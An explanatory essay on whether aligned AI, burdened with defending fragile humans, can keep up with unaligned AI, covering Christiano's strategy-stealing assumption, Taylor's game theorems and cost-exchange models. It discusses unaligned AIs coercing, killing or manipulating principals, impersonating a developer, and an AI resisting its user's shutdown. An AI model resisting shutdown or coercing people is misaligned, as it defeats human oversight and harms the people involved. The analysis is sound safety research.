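# Defending Vulnerable Humans as a Burden on Aligned AI in Conflict with Unaligned AI

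## The contest between aligned and unaligned AI, and the claim that resources decide it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people they serve want. Some alignment researchers expect that several very capable AI systems will exist at the same time and that some of them will pursue goals of their own. In a conflict, the systems that serve people would have to keep those people alive and free from coercion, which their rivals would not have to do, and they could not use the same resources to compete. The *defensive burden* is the share of resources that goes into this protection. Most of the direct writing on it is in forum posts and their comments, and the formal results behind the discussion are few and short.

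### The two sides and what they compete for

In this scenario, no single AI is in charge. Each AI system, or group of systems working together, controls some share of the world's computers, money, factories, land and energy. Some of these systems act for people. The person or group an AI acts for is its *principal*, a word economists use for someone who hires an agent.

"Aligned" has a fairly narrow meaning in this debate. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misread an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still count as aligned, because the word describes the assistant's motive, not their knowledge or ability. An aligned AI can therefore fail to protect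 its principals, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake. Christiano called the definition very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and perhaps even less clear what "what H wants" means.

An unaligned AI, as the term is used here, pursues goals that do not depend on human welfare or approval. It need not hate people or have any inner experience. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and that definition is enough here.

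The two sides may want completely different things from the future, so comparing their progress requires a common measure. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor observes that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final aim. Money, for example, would help both an agent that wants to build hospitals and one that wants to cover a planet with some useless object. Taylor argues that as long as nobody damages the world so badly that no agent can ever settle space, the fraction of the long-run future that humans control should end up close to the fraction of power they hold when settlement begins. Today's balance of power would then matter more than almost anything else.

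Some kinds of power are only useful to some agents, though. Taylor's example is a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years, and nobody knows which. People who expect green buy solar panels that absorb green light, and people who expect blue buy the other kind. Whoever guesses right will have much more energy, so a single number cannot describe how powerful anyone is today. For an AI whose user has no view about the sun, Taylor suggests copying the market. If 60% of everyone's panels absorb green, the AI puts 60% of the user's panel budget into green and 40% into blue. The user then produces the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns, though a user with a good forecast could do better. Taylor extends this approach to disagreements about how much the distant future matters and which parts of the universe are worth settling. Taylor proposes a general strategy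 in which the AI estimates what kinds of power a benchmark unaligned AI would try to acquire, and acquires the same kinds for its user.

In the meantime, the user is collecting *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that their owner can later use for many different purposes. An aligned side especially needs it because people have not yet worked out what they want in the long run. An unaligned AI with one fixed goal does not have to collect flexible influence first and can invest directly in its goal.

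### Ninety-nine groups against one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers an example in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. He hopes that humans could then keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, and he is willing to accept the 1% loss for the sake of the analysis. The example assumes that people have mostly solved alignment and that someone has then built an unaligned system anyway, by accident or on purpose.

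The reasoning behind the hope comes from a short piece of game theory by Taylor. In a *unit-sum game*, each player submits an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize into nonnegative shares that add up to one. The shares may also depend on X, an unknown fact about the environment. The game is *symmetric* if two players who swap actions also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same, so that shares don't depend on who the players are. A *coalition* is a set of players with a joint policy, which is a rule (possibly a random one) for choosing its members' actions. In the application to AI, each player stands for a small, equal unit of the world's resources and the prize is the long-run future, so a coalition's size is its share of resources.

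Taylor's Theorem 2 covers a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Whatever policies the other players have adopted, this coalition has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, and it gets that much for every possible value of X. With k equal to 100, this is Christiano's example:

1. The unaligned AI controls 1% of the players and follows some policy, P.
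2. The human side divides itself into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI.
3. Every group follows P. Where P involves chance, each group makes its own draw, independently of the others.
4. There are now 100 blocks of equal size, all following the same policy. Since the game is symmetric, each block expects the same share as every other, whatever X turns out to be.
5. The shares add up to one, so each block expects one hundredth of the prize, and the 99 human groups together expect 99 hundredths.

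The human side can copy whatever good strategy the unaligned AI finds, so it doesn't have to find one itself. To do this, each group on the human side needs only as much internal coordination as the unaligned AI already has. This addresses the worry that a small faction can keep secrets and spy more easily than a large one.

The copying argument gives small coalitions no such guarantee. Taylor's Theorem 1 concerns a game in which every player picks one of k options and the players who picked the most popular option split the prize. A coalition with more than half the players can choose an option at random and have all its members pick it. Outsiders can only guess the option, with a one in k chance of being right, so with enough options the majority takes nearly the whole prize. If unaligned AI held most of the world's resources, humans could be the outsiders in a game like this.

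### Why a majority can still lose

A majority is not always safe. Suppose five people each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less common colour win, each loser pays one dollar, and the winners split the money. The game is symmetric, and it is zero-sum, meaning that gains and losses cancel. If two of the five team up and always choose one red and one blue, the other three lose money as a group whatever they choose.

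If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player, who belongs to the pair, collects four dollars and the pair's blue player pays one, so the pair gains three dollars. Even if the trio sees the pair's choices in advance, the best it can do is split two and one, which puts three players on one colour and two on the other. The three losers pay a dollar each and the two winners collect $1.50 each, so the pair gains 50 cents and the trio loses 50 cents.

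This is consistent with Theorem 2, which guarantees a coalition of 60% only half the prize, because 2 is the largest whole number k for which 60% is at least (k − 1)/k. Adding one dollar to every payoff and dividing by five turns the colour game into a unit-sum game, in which the trio gets exactly half. The trio can field one copy of the pair, but this leaves one player over, who pays. In some games, even a side with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the prize. At 99% there is no leftover, which is one reason Christiano's example looks so comfortable. At 60% or 65%, a coalition's share of influence can fall well below its share of resources, even in a perfectly symmetric world.

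Two other features of the theorem matter when people are involved. First, it concerns only a side's expected share. A game in which one randomly drawn player takes the whole prize is still symmetric and unit-sum, and in that game a side with 99% of the resources would expect 99% of the future but have a 1% chance of getting none of it. Second, the theorem assumes a fixed prize that no player can destroy any part of, so it doesn't cover attacks that leave everyone worse off.

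Copying is also harder in practice than in theory. If an unaligned AI plans to buy the empty plot next to its own factory, 99 other groups cannot buy the same plot. They would have to copy the AI's way of turning its position into more resources, and Taylor says it's not obvious how to describe another agent's policy in those terms. The theorem also takes the rival's policy as given, whereas in an actual conflict the human side would need either to observe that policy or to have AI systems good enough to work it out independently. The argument therefore applies only once alignment is mostly solved, because a human side whose own AIs were weaker, or were working against it, could copy very little.

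### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano calls the assumption that carries the theorem over to the real world the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence" over the future. The term comes from the theory of two-player games, where a player can sometimes prove that the opponent has no winning strategy by showing that the player could use any such strategy first.

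The assumption requires that humans have a strategy analogous to the unaligned AI's, and that this strategy gives them flexible influence. The unaligned AI's version may instead achieve that AI's goals directly. An aligned AI without a fixed final goal cannot copy its rival's plan exactly. It has to turn a plan for reaching one particular end into a plan for staying able to reach many ends, and the assumption is that little is lost in doing so.

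*Competitive symmetry* means that equal resources give the aligned and unaligned sides equal prospects. Every step of the 99-group argument depends on it. Dividing the human side into 99 groups helps only if humans can do as much with 1% of the world's resources as the rival can. The groups can follow P only if the moves in P are open to humans. The equal split at the end holds only if the same moves bring the same results for both sides. If the human side had to give up some of its resources before play began, the 99 groups would no longer each match the rival.

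Christiano meant the assumption as a premise that a designer could use to show that a certain AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai, replying under the post, thought it worked more like a research goal of finding out what would make the assumption true and then bringing that about. Christiano said he would welcome a better name for the goal. Dai also pointed out that people, including himself, conflate this claim with a stronger one, that holding a similar amount of flexible influence would turn out well for humanity. The first claim could be true and the second false, because people with plenty of influence might still waste it. Christiano agreed that he worried about people handing their resources to some unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

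Mohseni's model gives a reason to doubt that a rival with 1% of the resources would stay at 1%. Mohseni assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans, and a misaligned variant leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread exactly when *σq* is smaller than *x*. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* is 5% and nobody monitors. The aligned side's lead then shrinks by 5% in every round of growth, and a lead of 99 to 1 is gone after about 90 rounds. If monitors instead catch half of the misaligned variants and take a fifth of the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is 10%, which is more than 5%, and the misaligned variants die out. Mohseni concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough, because even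 among AIs that all care about people to some degree, a single insufficiently aligned one with resources can pull the human share down to what people needed to be as well off as before AI, or lower.

How much this counts against Christiano depends on what people do with their 5%. If they invest it, it is still flexible influence in human hands. The human side loses only what they consume or spend on staying alive. So Mohseni's *x* is a different quantity from the defensive burden, though the compounding works the same way for any resources that one side has to spend every round and the other does not. He also explicitly assumes that variants which keep more resources spread at the expense of the rest. A human side with 99% of all resources might be able to prevent that.

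Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and the fourth is that humans are physically fragile in a way that an unaligned AI need not be. Fragility is an odd item on the list because Taylor's game does not include it. Her players are interchangeable units of resources, and none is a person whom the others must keep alive. Whether the assumption survives Christiano's list is still disputed, and Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* returns to its failures.

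If only one side has such people to defend, three questions arise. What share of the aligned side's resources would defending them take? Is that share large enough to break competitive symmetry, so that a side with most of the world's resources would still lose ground to a much smaller rival? And what could people and their AI systems do, before or during a conflict, to reduce it?

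## What makes a human principal fragile

A *fragile principal* is someone whom an attacker can kill, coerce or manipulate more easily than it could disable the AI that serves them. An aligned AI might run on thousands of machines in many countries, with copies ready to take over when some of them fail, while the person it works for has one body that needs air, food and sleep. If destroying the machines were the easier way to stop the AI, an attacker would do that instead. People can therefore become more fragile in this sense because their AI systems become harder to disable, even if they themselves are no easier to hurt.

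Human fragility puts the human side at a disadvantage only if the unaligned AI has no equally vulnerable target of its own. The fourth item on Christiano's list is a short argument that it might have none.

### The argument step by step

Christiano makes the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People want to stay alive, so an AI that tries to do what they want will try to keep them alive.
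2. People have not yet worked out what they want in the long run. They may have to survive to have the time and space to do so, and to tell their AI the answer.
3. An AI that only cares about making paperclips (a stock example of a goal that is worthless to people) needs nobody to be alive for its goal to make sense, and nobody to explain the goal to it.
4. The paperclip AI can therefore gain an advantage by threatening people's lives or the ecosystems they rely on, and the human side may have no matching threat to make.

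It is hard to dispute that an aligned AI would try to keep people alive, because this follows from the meaning of "aligned" and the fact that nearly everyone wants to live. Christiano is less sure that people must survive to give instructions, and writes only that they "may" need to, since somebody might put them into cold storage and revive them later.

The last step is the easiest to doubt, because machines have physical dependencies too. Christiano allows that the complex infrastructure behind them could be a bigger liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. The argument therefore concerns the difference in what each side has to protect and does not require machines to be invulnerable.

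An aligned AI, however, needs electricity and chips as much as its rival does, so in an ordinary contest the human side has to defend both its machines and its people. The rival's dependence on machines helps humans only if the conflict goes so badly that both sides lose most of their computers, because people could live through that and rebuild, but an AI would have nothing to run on.

### Why it matters that the person is at hand

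Christiano thinks the fundamental long-term problem is in how an aligned AI's goal is constructed. Suppose a woman's will tells her executor to sell the house and spend the money as her brother thinks best. The will is short, and it is complete as long as her brother is alive. If he dies, the executor won't know what to do with the money. She could have tried to list her brother's opinion on every possible use of it, but the document would have been enormous, she doesn't know most of his opinions, and he hasn't formed many of them yet.

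The instruction "do what this human wants" depends on the human it refers to. Christiano argues that it is a simple description of human values only "if you actually have the human in hand". The instruction to make paperclips, by contrast, contains everything the AI needs. It can be copied onto any number of machines, and an enemy would have to destroy every copy to get rid of it.

Killing the principal would not necessarily stop an aligned AI immediately. During a conflict, much of its work is gathering flexible influence, and it could continue without knowing what the influence was for. The problem would come later, when it had to decide how to use that influence. Until then, the attacker's gain depends on what the designers told the AI to do if its principal died. If the AI shuts down, the attacker has removed a competitor by killing one person. If it carries on by its own best guess,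 the attacker gains much less, but this leaves a powerful AI that nobody can correct.

Some proposals would make an AI depend even more heavily on its principals. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to cooperate when people try to correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them, because they expect more capable models to slip out of human control by default. But such a model would lose its whole objective if all the designated people died in a conflict.

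### Beneficiaries and sources of instructions

An AI can depend on people as *beneficiaries*, whose lives and interests it tries to protect, and as the *source of its instructions*, whose judgement determines what it does. Most principals are both. Christiano notes that for humans in particular it may be hard to separate "humans as repository of values" from "humans as an object of preferences", which he thinks may make people harder to defend.

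The two ways of depending on people are still different. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the eleven failures into groups and put human fragility in two of them. One group is about some goals making influence easier to gather than others, and fragility belongs there because some values need humans who survive continuously and know what to eventually spend the resources on. The other is about things people care about besides influence, which include staying alive.

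*Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, draws a similar line. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude should act. Other people in a conversation, such as the other party when Claude is translating or negotiating for someone, are not principals, but Claude should still care about their interests. An AI built this way has many beneficiaries who never give it an order. A rival could put pressure on it by threatening any of them, so the people who make the aligned side vulnerable can far outnumber its principals.

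An aligned AI can depend on people as beneficiaries and as a source of instructions, and each kind of dependence creates its own liability. Every death among the beneficiaries is a loss that the survival of others does not make up for. If several people can direct the AI, however, it can carry on after some of them die. It may also eventually stop needing instructions, if people finish working out what they want and the AI keeps a reliable record of it, but people would still be its beneficiaries.

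A measure that fixes one liability may therefore do nothing for the other. Hiding a few trusted people in a safe place would preserve the AI's source of instructions but leave billions of others exposed. Storing people for later revival might also preserve that source, though Christiano expects that most people would be very unhappy in a world that needed this, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary. Conversely, an AI could keep everyone on Earth physically safe and still lose its source of instructions if its rival were good enough at changing their minds.

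### Changing what the principal wants

The fifth item on Christiano's list is fragility to persuasion. Using himself as the example, he points out that if an AI defines its values as whatever Paul wants, someone can interfere with it by changing what Paul wants, without having to kill him.

An attacker might well prefer manipulating Paul to killing him. Killing him at most takes his AI out of the competition, whereas manipulating him could put the AI, and everything it controls, to work for the attacker. The human side cannot do the same to the paperclip AI. Each side can lie to the other about facts or try to break into the other's machines and alter the software, but the paperclip AI serves no person whose change of heart would change its goal.

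Christiano thinks manipulation is easier to defend against than physical attack, because people could stop talking to others except in extremely controlled settings. But he suggests manipulation could still turn out to be the worse problem, because people may not be willing to do this. He guesses that they would be fairly happy to isolate themselves physically from anything scary, but would lose far more by cutting themselves off from other people.

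Isolating a principal could also damage the judgement it is meant to protect. People work out what they want partly by talking to one another, and a person who never hears a new argument is unlikely to get very far. So an AI cannot protect its principal's judgement just by preventing any change in it. Christiano says he certainly endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation. But if someone ran a brute-force search for an argument that would convince a person to maximise the complexity of the future, he would not assume that the person's new opinion was fine. He gives no rule for distinguishing the two cases, and an AI that guarded a person's judgement would need one.

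Christiano separately lists the possibility that some values are easier to spread than others. A simple ideology might win converts more easily than a subtle set of values, and people with subtle values could not copy that strategy. Christiano considers this ultimately more important than fragility because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI. It does not require an attack on any particular AI's principal, and it would be a problem even if everyone's AI systems were perfectly loyal.

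### Five test cases

An AI might serve one person or all eight billion. Guarding one person takes relatively few resources, but a single successful attack ends the instructions and kills the only beneficiary. A large population is a more secure source of instructions because killing everyone is far harder. However, the AI then has more people to defend, and an attacker who can reach only one small town can still threaten some of them.

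When an AI has more than one principal, their fragility also depends on how many of them must agree to give an instruction. Suppose any one of twelve trustees can direct the AI alone. An attacker who kills eleven of them has not cut off the instructions, but an attacker who coerces one can give its own orders. Requiring seven of the twelve to agree protects better against coercion but worse against killing, because the attacker must coerce seven trustees to give an order but only has to kill six to prevent any order at all.

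Next, suppose someone writes down everything the principal values, and the AI works from that text instead of taking instructions from people. Killing the principal or changing their mind would not change the text, and the AI could keep a copy on every machine it has. In this respect it would be as sturdy as the paperclip AI. But a text that captured what people value would almost certainly include their staying alive, so the AI would still have people to defend, and threats against them would still work.

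The text would also be very hard to get right. Potham and Harms argue that current approaches to alignment struggle with the complexity of specifying values, and they contrast loading a fixed set of values into an AI with leaving people able to steer it. Following only the text would make the AI less fragile by making it harder to correct, since the principal could not fix a mistake in the text by pointing it out.

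An unaligned AI could also have something fragile to defend. For example, its only goal might be to preserve the computer it first ran on, with no copy counting as a substitute. The computer isn't a principal, because it gives no instructions, but the AI would have to guard it much as an aligned AI guards people, and the human side could threaten it. An AI is vulnerable in this way when its goal refers to something breakable, whether or not that goal is good for people.

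It is hard to say how many unaligned AIs would have such goals. In Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources spread at the expense of the others. This gives some reason to expect few AIs with such goals after a long competition, since an unaligned AI that used much of its resources to guard one machine would tend to lose out to those with nothing to guard. A newly built AI has not been through this selection, so its goals might include many odd attachments.

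A principal might also be willing to die for the cause, and tell her AI never to give anything up to save her. An aligned AI tries to do what she wants, so threatening her would gain an attacker very little. Christiano makes the related point that someone who cared only about the future might be willing to defend themselves at the cost of short-term value. But if the attacker killed her, her instructions would end unless she had named a successor. She may also change her mind when the threat comes, and the AI would then have to choose between her earlier order and her present one. She can only make this decision for herself, so if the AI also serves her neighbours, it still has to protect them, including children too young to agree to such an order.

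Finally, an AI might serve an institution instead of a person. Institutions often outlive their members, so a company can survive the death of any one of them. Claude's principals, for example, include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models, and the people who use them. But a company can only give instructions through people and messages, and an attacker can fake a message. Anthropic warns that people may imitate the company to manipulate Claude. It wants Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. A successful impersonator could misdirect the AI without hurting or persuading anyone at Anthropic.

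An institution is not really independent of its people either. Christiano also argues that a company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any individual, but mostly because of its alliance with its employees and shareholders. Bureaucracies seem to him much weaker than humans at defending themselves and acquiring resources. If an attacker killed or coerced enough of the staff, little of the institution would be left for the AI to serve. The AI could keep following the charter, but it would then be working from a written text, with the same difficulty in correcting mistakes. If the charter ranked the institution's survival above its members' lives, threats against the members might stop influencing the AI, but only because it was no longer trying very hard to protect them.

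### When the principal is a handicap without any attack

Wei Dai, in his comments on the post, argues that a human principal can hold an AI back even if nobody harms or manipulates them. The person will make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals would avoid. A corrigible AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than an AI that correctly understands the person's goals and pursues them with superhuman planning. Dai expects the gap to be especially large when unaligned AIs can exploit human errors.

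Dai's objection also bears on the copying argument, because one kind of human mistake is being unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and people cannot copy what they don't understand. Dai sees a fundamental tension between respecting a user's short-term preferences and competing successfully over the long term. He thinks it is unjustified to treat strategy-stealing as the default without a detailed account of how a human and an AI together could do both.

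Christiano replied that he had in mind broader preferences than a command like "start a car company". The user might ask the AI to make money and to make sure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Better still, the user might ask it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". On this view, the AI works out the strategy for achieving the user's aim.

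Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had earlier described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the vagueness of "short-term preferences" let Christiano use the narrow meaning when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and the broad meaning when arguing that it would be competitive.

Christiano answered that the narrow methods were only steps in training. The AI people eventually deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of which resources are valuable would reflect everything unaligned AIs know. He also said he used "preferences" to mean what people would want on reflection, since a user may not be able to tell, for example, whether they are still in control of a situation.

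This reply led Dai to worry that an AI might resist when its user physically tries to switch it off, if it decides, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. The older idea of corrigibility was meant to rule out such resistance. Christiano replied that corrigibility differs from serving someone's reflective preferences, and that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases "for robustness reasons", even where people would not prefer it on reflection.

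Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano argued that if the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, the user would rate their AI more highly if it did what those agents do. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where the human player can see that the opponent is taking better positions but can't respond except by handing every decision to their own AI that plays directly to win.

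Dai and Christiano are closer here than the exchange suggests. A player who says "win this game for me" gives an instruction about as broad as those Christiano describes and also hands over every move, which is what Dai says it would take. They still disagree about whether a person who has done this is in control. A chess player at least knows what winning means, but a user who asks for flexible influence has to be able to take it back later and decide how to use it. The AI's skill at gathering influence doesn't guarantee that.

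If deferring to people makes an AI less competitive, that disadvantage adds to the burden of defending them. How an AI defers also affects how fragile its principal is. If it carries out every order literally, an attacker who captures the principal also gains control of the AI. If it acts on what the principal would want on reflection, it can ignore an order given under duress, and it needs less contact with the principal during a conflict. But it then has to judge which orders are genuine, and if it judges wrongly, it may ignore a real order to stop.

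## How to measure the defensive burden

The effect of human fragility on a contest for influence depends on the size of the defensive burden. At a burden of 10%, a tenth of the human side's money, computers and power stations is used to protect people, and only the rest is left for competing.

The model that follows is only an illustration. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers are examples, not estimates.

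### Two sides and a cost ratio

Suppose the aligned side holds a share *a* of the world's resources and an unaligned rival holds the rest, *u*. The rival spends an amount *x* on attacking people. To cancel the attack, the aligned side has to spend *c* times as much. The number *c* is the *cost-exchange ratio*, and if it is 10, each dollar of attack costs the human side ten dollars of defence. So

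burden = *cx* / *a*

Whether a defence cancels an attack depends on the *protection standard*, which is how many people must survive and in what condition. Preventing every death takes more resources than preventing the collapse of a country, so the same attack has a higher *c* under the stricter standard.

Attacking also costs the rival something, so a heavy burden on the human side does not necessarily help it. Before the attack, the aligned side's lead is *a*/*u*. Afterwards, the aligned side has *a* − *cx* left and the rival has *u* − *x*. The rival has gained ground if the lead is now smaller:

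(*a* − *cx*) / (*u* − *x*) < *a* / *u*

Multiplying both sides by *u*(*u* − *x*) gives *ua* − *ucx* < *au* − *ax*. The term *au* is on both sides and drops out, and dividing by *x* leaves *uc* > *a*, or

*c* > *a* / *u*

An attack therefore improves the rival's relative position only if the cost-exchange ratio is larger than the aligned side's lead. This threshold doesn't depend on the amount *x*, so it is the same for a small raid and a huge campaign.

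In Christiano's example, 99 groups defend against one rival, and each of the 100 holds 1% of the world's resources. If the rival spends *x* on an attack and defending against it takes *cx*, the 99 groups can split that equally, so each spends *cx*/99. This is more than the rival spends only if *c* is above 99.

In this table the aligned side starts with 99 units and the rival with 1, and the rival spends half of what it has on attacks.

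| Cost-exchange ratio | Aligned side spends | Burden | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5% | 188 to 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 25% | 148 to 1 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 50% | 99 to 1 |
| 150 | 75 | 76% | 48 to 1 |

At a ratio of 50, the human side loses a quarter of its resources but ends up further ahead, because the rival loses half of its own. The burden is largest when the rival spends everything and has nothing left to compete with. It is then about 10% of the human side's resources at a ratio of 10 and about half at a ratio of 50.

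With equal shares the threshold is 1, so the rival's share grows as soon as defence takes more resources than attack. If each side has 50 units and the human side must use 2 units to defend against each unit of attack, an attack using 10 units leaves the human side with 30 and the rival with 40. With a lead of 9 to 1 the threshold is 9, so the human side can withstand a very unfavourable ratio, but with a narrow lead even a mildly unfavourable one reduces its share.

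### Many places to defend

One reason the cost-exchange ratio *c* would be large is that it grows with the number of places where people live. Suppose there are *N* places and the rival can send its whole attack of *x* units to any one of them. The defender must protect them all in advance because it doesn't know which one the rival will attack. If *k* units of defence at a place cancel one unit of attack there, the defender needs *kx* units at each place, or *Nkx* in total, so *c* = *kN*.

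A defender can need far fewer resources than an attacker at each place and still lose. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a longstanding military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's force to break through at a given point. As a loose analogy, that figure makes *k* one third. With 30 places to defend, the ratio is 10, and with 300 it is 100, just past the threshold for a 99-to-1 majority.

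*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a starker version of this problem, in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker has to win only one. This gives the defender a *weakest-link* problem and the attacker a *best-shot* problem. The paper finds that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. Even if defence has the advantage on every front, the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are enough of them, and in equilibrium the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

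*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives formulas for a contest over *n* fronts. On each front, the defender's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total spending there. Holding every front is worth *v*<sub>D</sub> to the defender, and breaking through on any front is worth *v*<sub>A</sub> to the attacker. Neither side recovers what it spends.

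If *v*<sub>D</sub> is at least *n* − 1 times *v*<sub>A</sub>, the defender always defends every front and spends *v*<sub>D</sub>/*v*<sub>A</sub> times as much as the attacker. Below that point, the defender fights only some of the time. When it fights, it spends *n* − 1 times as much as the attacker, and its chance of holding every front is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most about 37%.

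Suppose there are four fronts, and success is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. The defender spends about 64 in total, the attacker spends about 13, and the defender holds all four fronts a little under half the time. If success is worth 80 to the attacker instead, the defender gives up one time in six and its average payoff is zero. If success is worth 40 to the attacker but there are 101 fronts, the defender fights only 5% of the time, by the same formulas.

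This makes it hard to measure the burden by actual spending. With 101 fronts, the defender's average spending falls from about 64 to under 4. Its burden looks tiny only because it has mostly stopped defending. Relations between states may show a similar pattern. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm. In the model, the arms needed to deter attack cost little when defence has a strong advantage and cost most when offence has an intermediate advantage. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller and quicker. Low defensive spending could therefore mean either that people are safe or that protecting them is hopeless.

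In Clark and Konrad's equilibrium, the attacker spreads its effort over every front, whereas in the calculation with *N* places it concentrates on one. Kovenock and colleagues tested this with 96 students at Purdue University, who played attackers and defenders of four targets for money. The theory predicted that attackers would hit all four targets, but they attacked at most one more than half the time and all four less than a quarter of the time. Students' behavior in a laboratory is weak evidence about how an AI would attack, but Kovenock and colleagues also describe a version of the game in which the stronger force on a front always wins. In that version, even a perfectly rational attacker picks one target at random, while the defender has to cover all of them or none.

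### Sharing and choosing defences

A cost-exchange ratio of *kN* assumes that protecting one site does nothing for any other. The political scientist Robert Powell relaxed this assumption in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), which analyses how a defender should divide scarce resources against an adversary that chooses its targets strategically. In his baseline case the sites are independent, as in the calculation above. He then lets the defender also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed.

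Shared protection can greatly reduce the ratio. In the example with 300 places, the ratio was 100. If a shared measure stops nine tenths of the rival's effort before it reaches anyone, each place needs only a tenth as much local defence, and the ratio drops to 10 plus whatever the shared measure adds. The number of places is therefore a poor guide to the burden unless one also knows how much of the defence they can share.

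A defender who can't protect everything has to choose what to protect. Suppose there are three towns where an unopposed attack would do 90, 60 and 30 units of harm respectively, and each unit of defence in a town prevents one unit of harm there. The attacker will strike wherever it can do the most harm. A defender with 30 units of defence should put them all into the first town, which reduces the worst possible attack from 90 to 60. Splitting them equally among the towns would only reduce it to 80. The next 60 units should be split equally between the first two towns, so that an attack on any of the three would do 30 units of harm. The defender should start protecting the third town only after that. Reducing the worst attack to zero takes a total of 180 units.

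This strategy leaves the smallest town undefended for a long time, which may be the right way to limit damage. But an aligned AI might serve the people in that town, and they would not accept a plan that treats them as the least important target. A standard that protects everyone equally rules out much of the saving that a clever allocation makes possible.

Which side must succeed everywhere depends on what each side needs to win. If the rival needs only one of its many copies to survive, the human side must succeed against every copy. Chowdhury et al. (2016) give the example of terrorist groups attacking a country, where any successful attack serves the groups' purposes and the intelligence agencies lose if even one succeeds.

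The rival's advantage here concerns survival, however. A single copy on a hidden machine has survived, but it has almost no influence. To keep its 1% of the world's resources, the rival also has to protect its factories, power supplies and computers, which are much harder to hide and which it needs in large numbers. People could also be in the easier position if success meant only that some humans survive somewhere, because the attacker would then have to reach every refuge. Nearly everyone wants more than that, so the human side has to defend many places at once.

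### When extra spending starts to favour the defender

So far *c* has been the same at every scale of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that older definitions of the balance between offence and defence rest on this unstated assumption. Under one such definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if a state needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, which would imply that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead treat the ratio as a function of the defender's investment and ask how it changes as both sides spend more.

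Their model of a ground invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces. Only a limited number of troops can be useful at one point. In their main example, the front has ten points, at most one unit of force fits at a point, and breaking through takes twice the defender's force there. Success is the size of the force that gets through.

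Suppose both sides have the same total force. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each of the ten points. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points and gets 1.2 through in total. With three units each, it again gets 1.2 through, and with four, 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker would lose a full unit at any point it attacked, and no more than one unit fits there, so nothing gets through. Adding to the attacker's force beyond this makes no difference.

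Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or *OD-scaling*. Extra spending helps the attacker at low levels of investment, when the attacker can exploit gaps in the defender's coverage, and helps the defender at high levels, once those gaps close. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which covered only part of the country's eastern border before the Second World War. Germany took advantage of the uncovered part when it invaded in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for leaving it uncovered, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had double the resources.

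Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of the search for *zero days*, which are software flaws that the developers don't know about. The attacker benefits from a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If a system has ten flaws and both sides search at random with equal effort, the attacker will have on average 0.9 usable flaws when each side has found one, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 again when each has found nine, and none when each has found all ten. Better search tools would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, though they add that if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender would benefit from the start.

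This pattern appears if full coverage of a point stops nearly every attack there, the defender can reach full coverage everywhere, lower levels of spending leave gaps big enough to exploit, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

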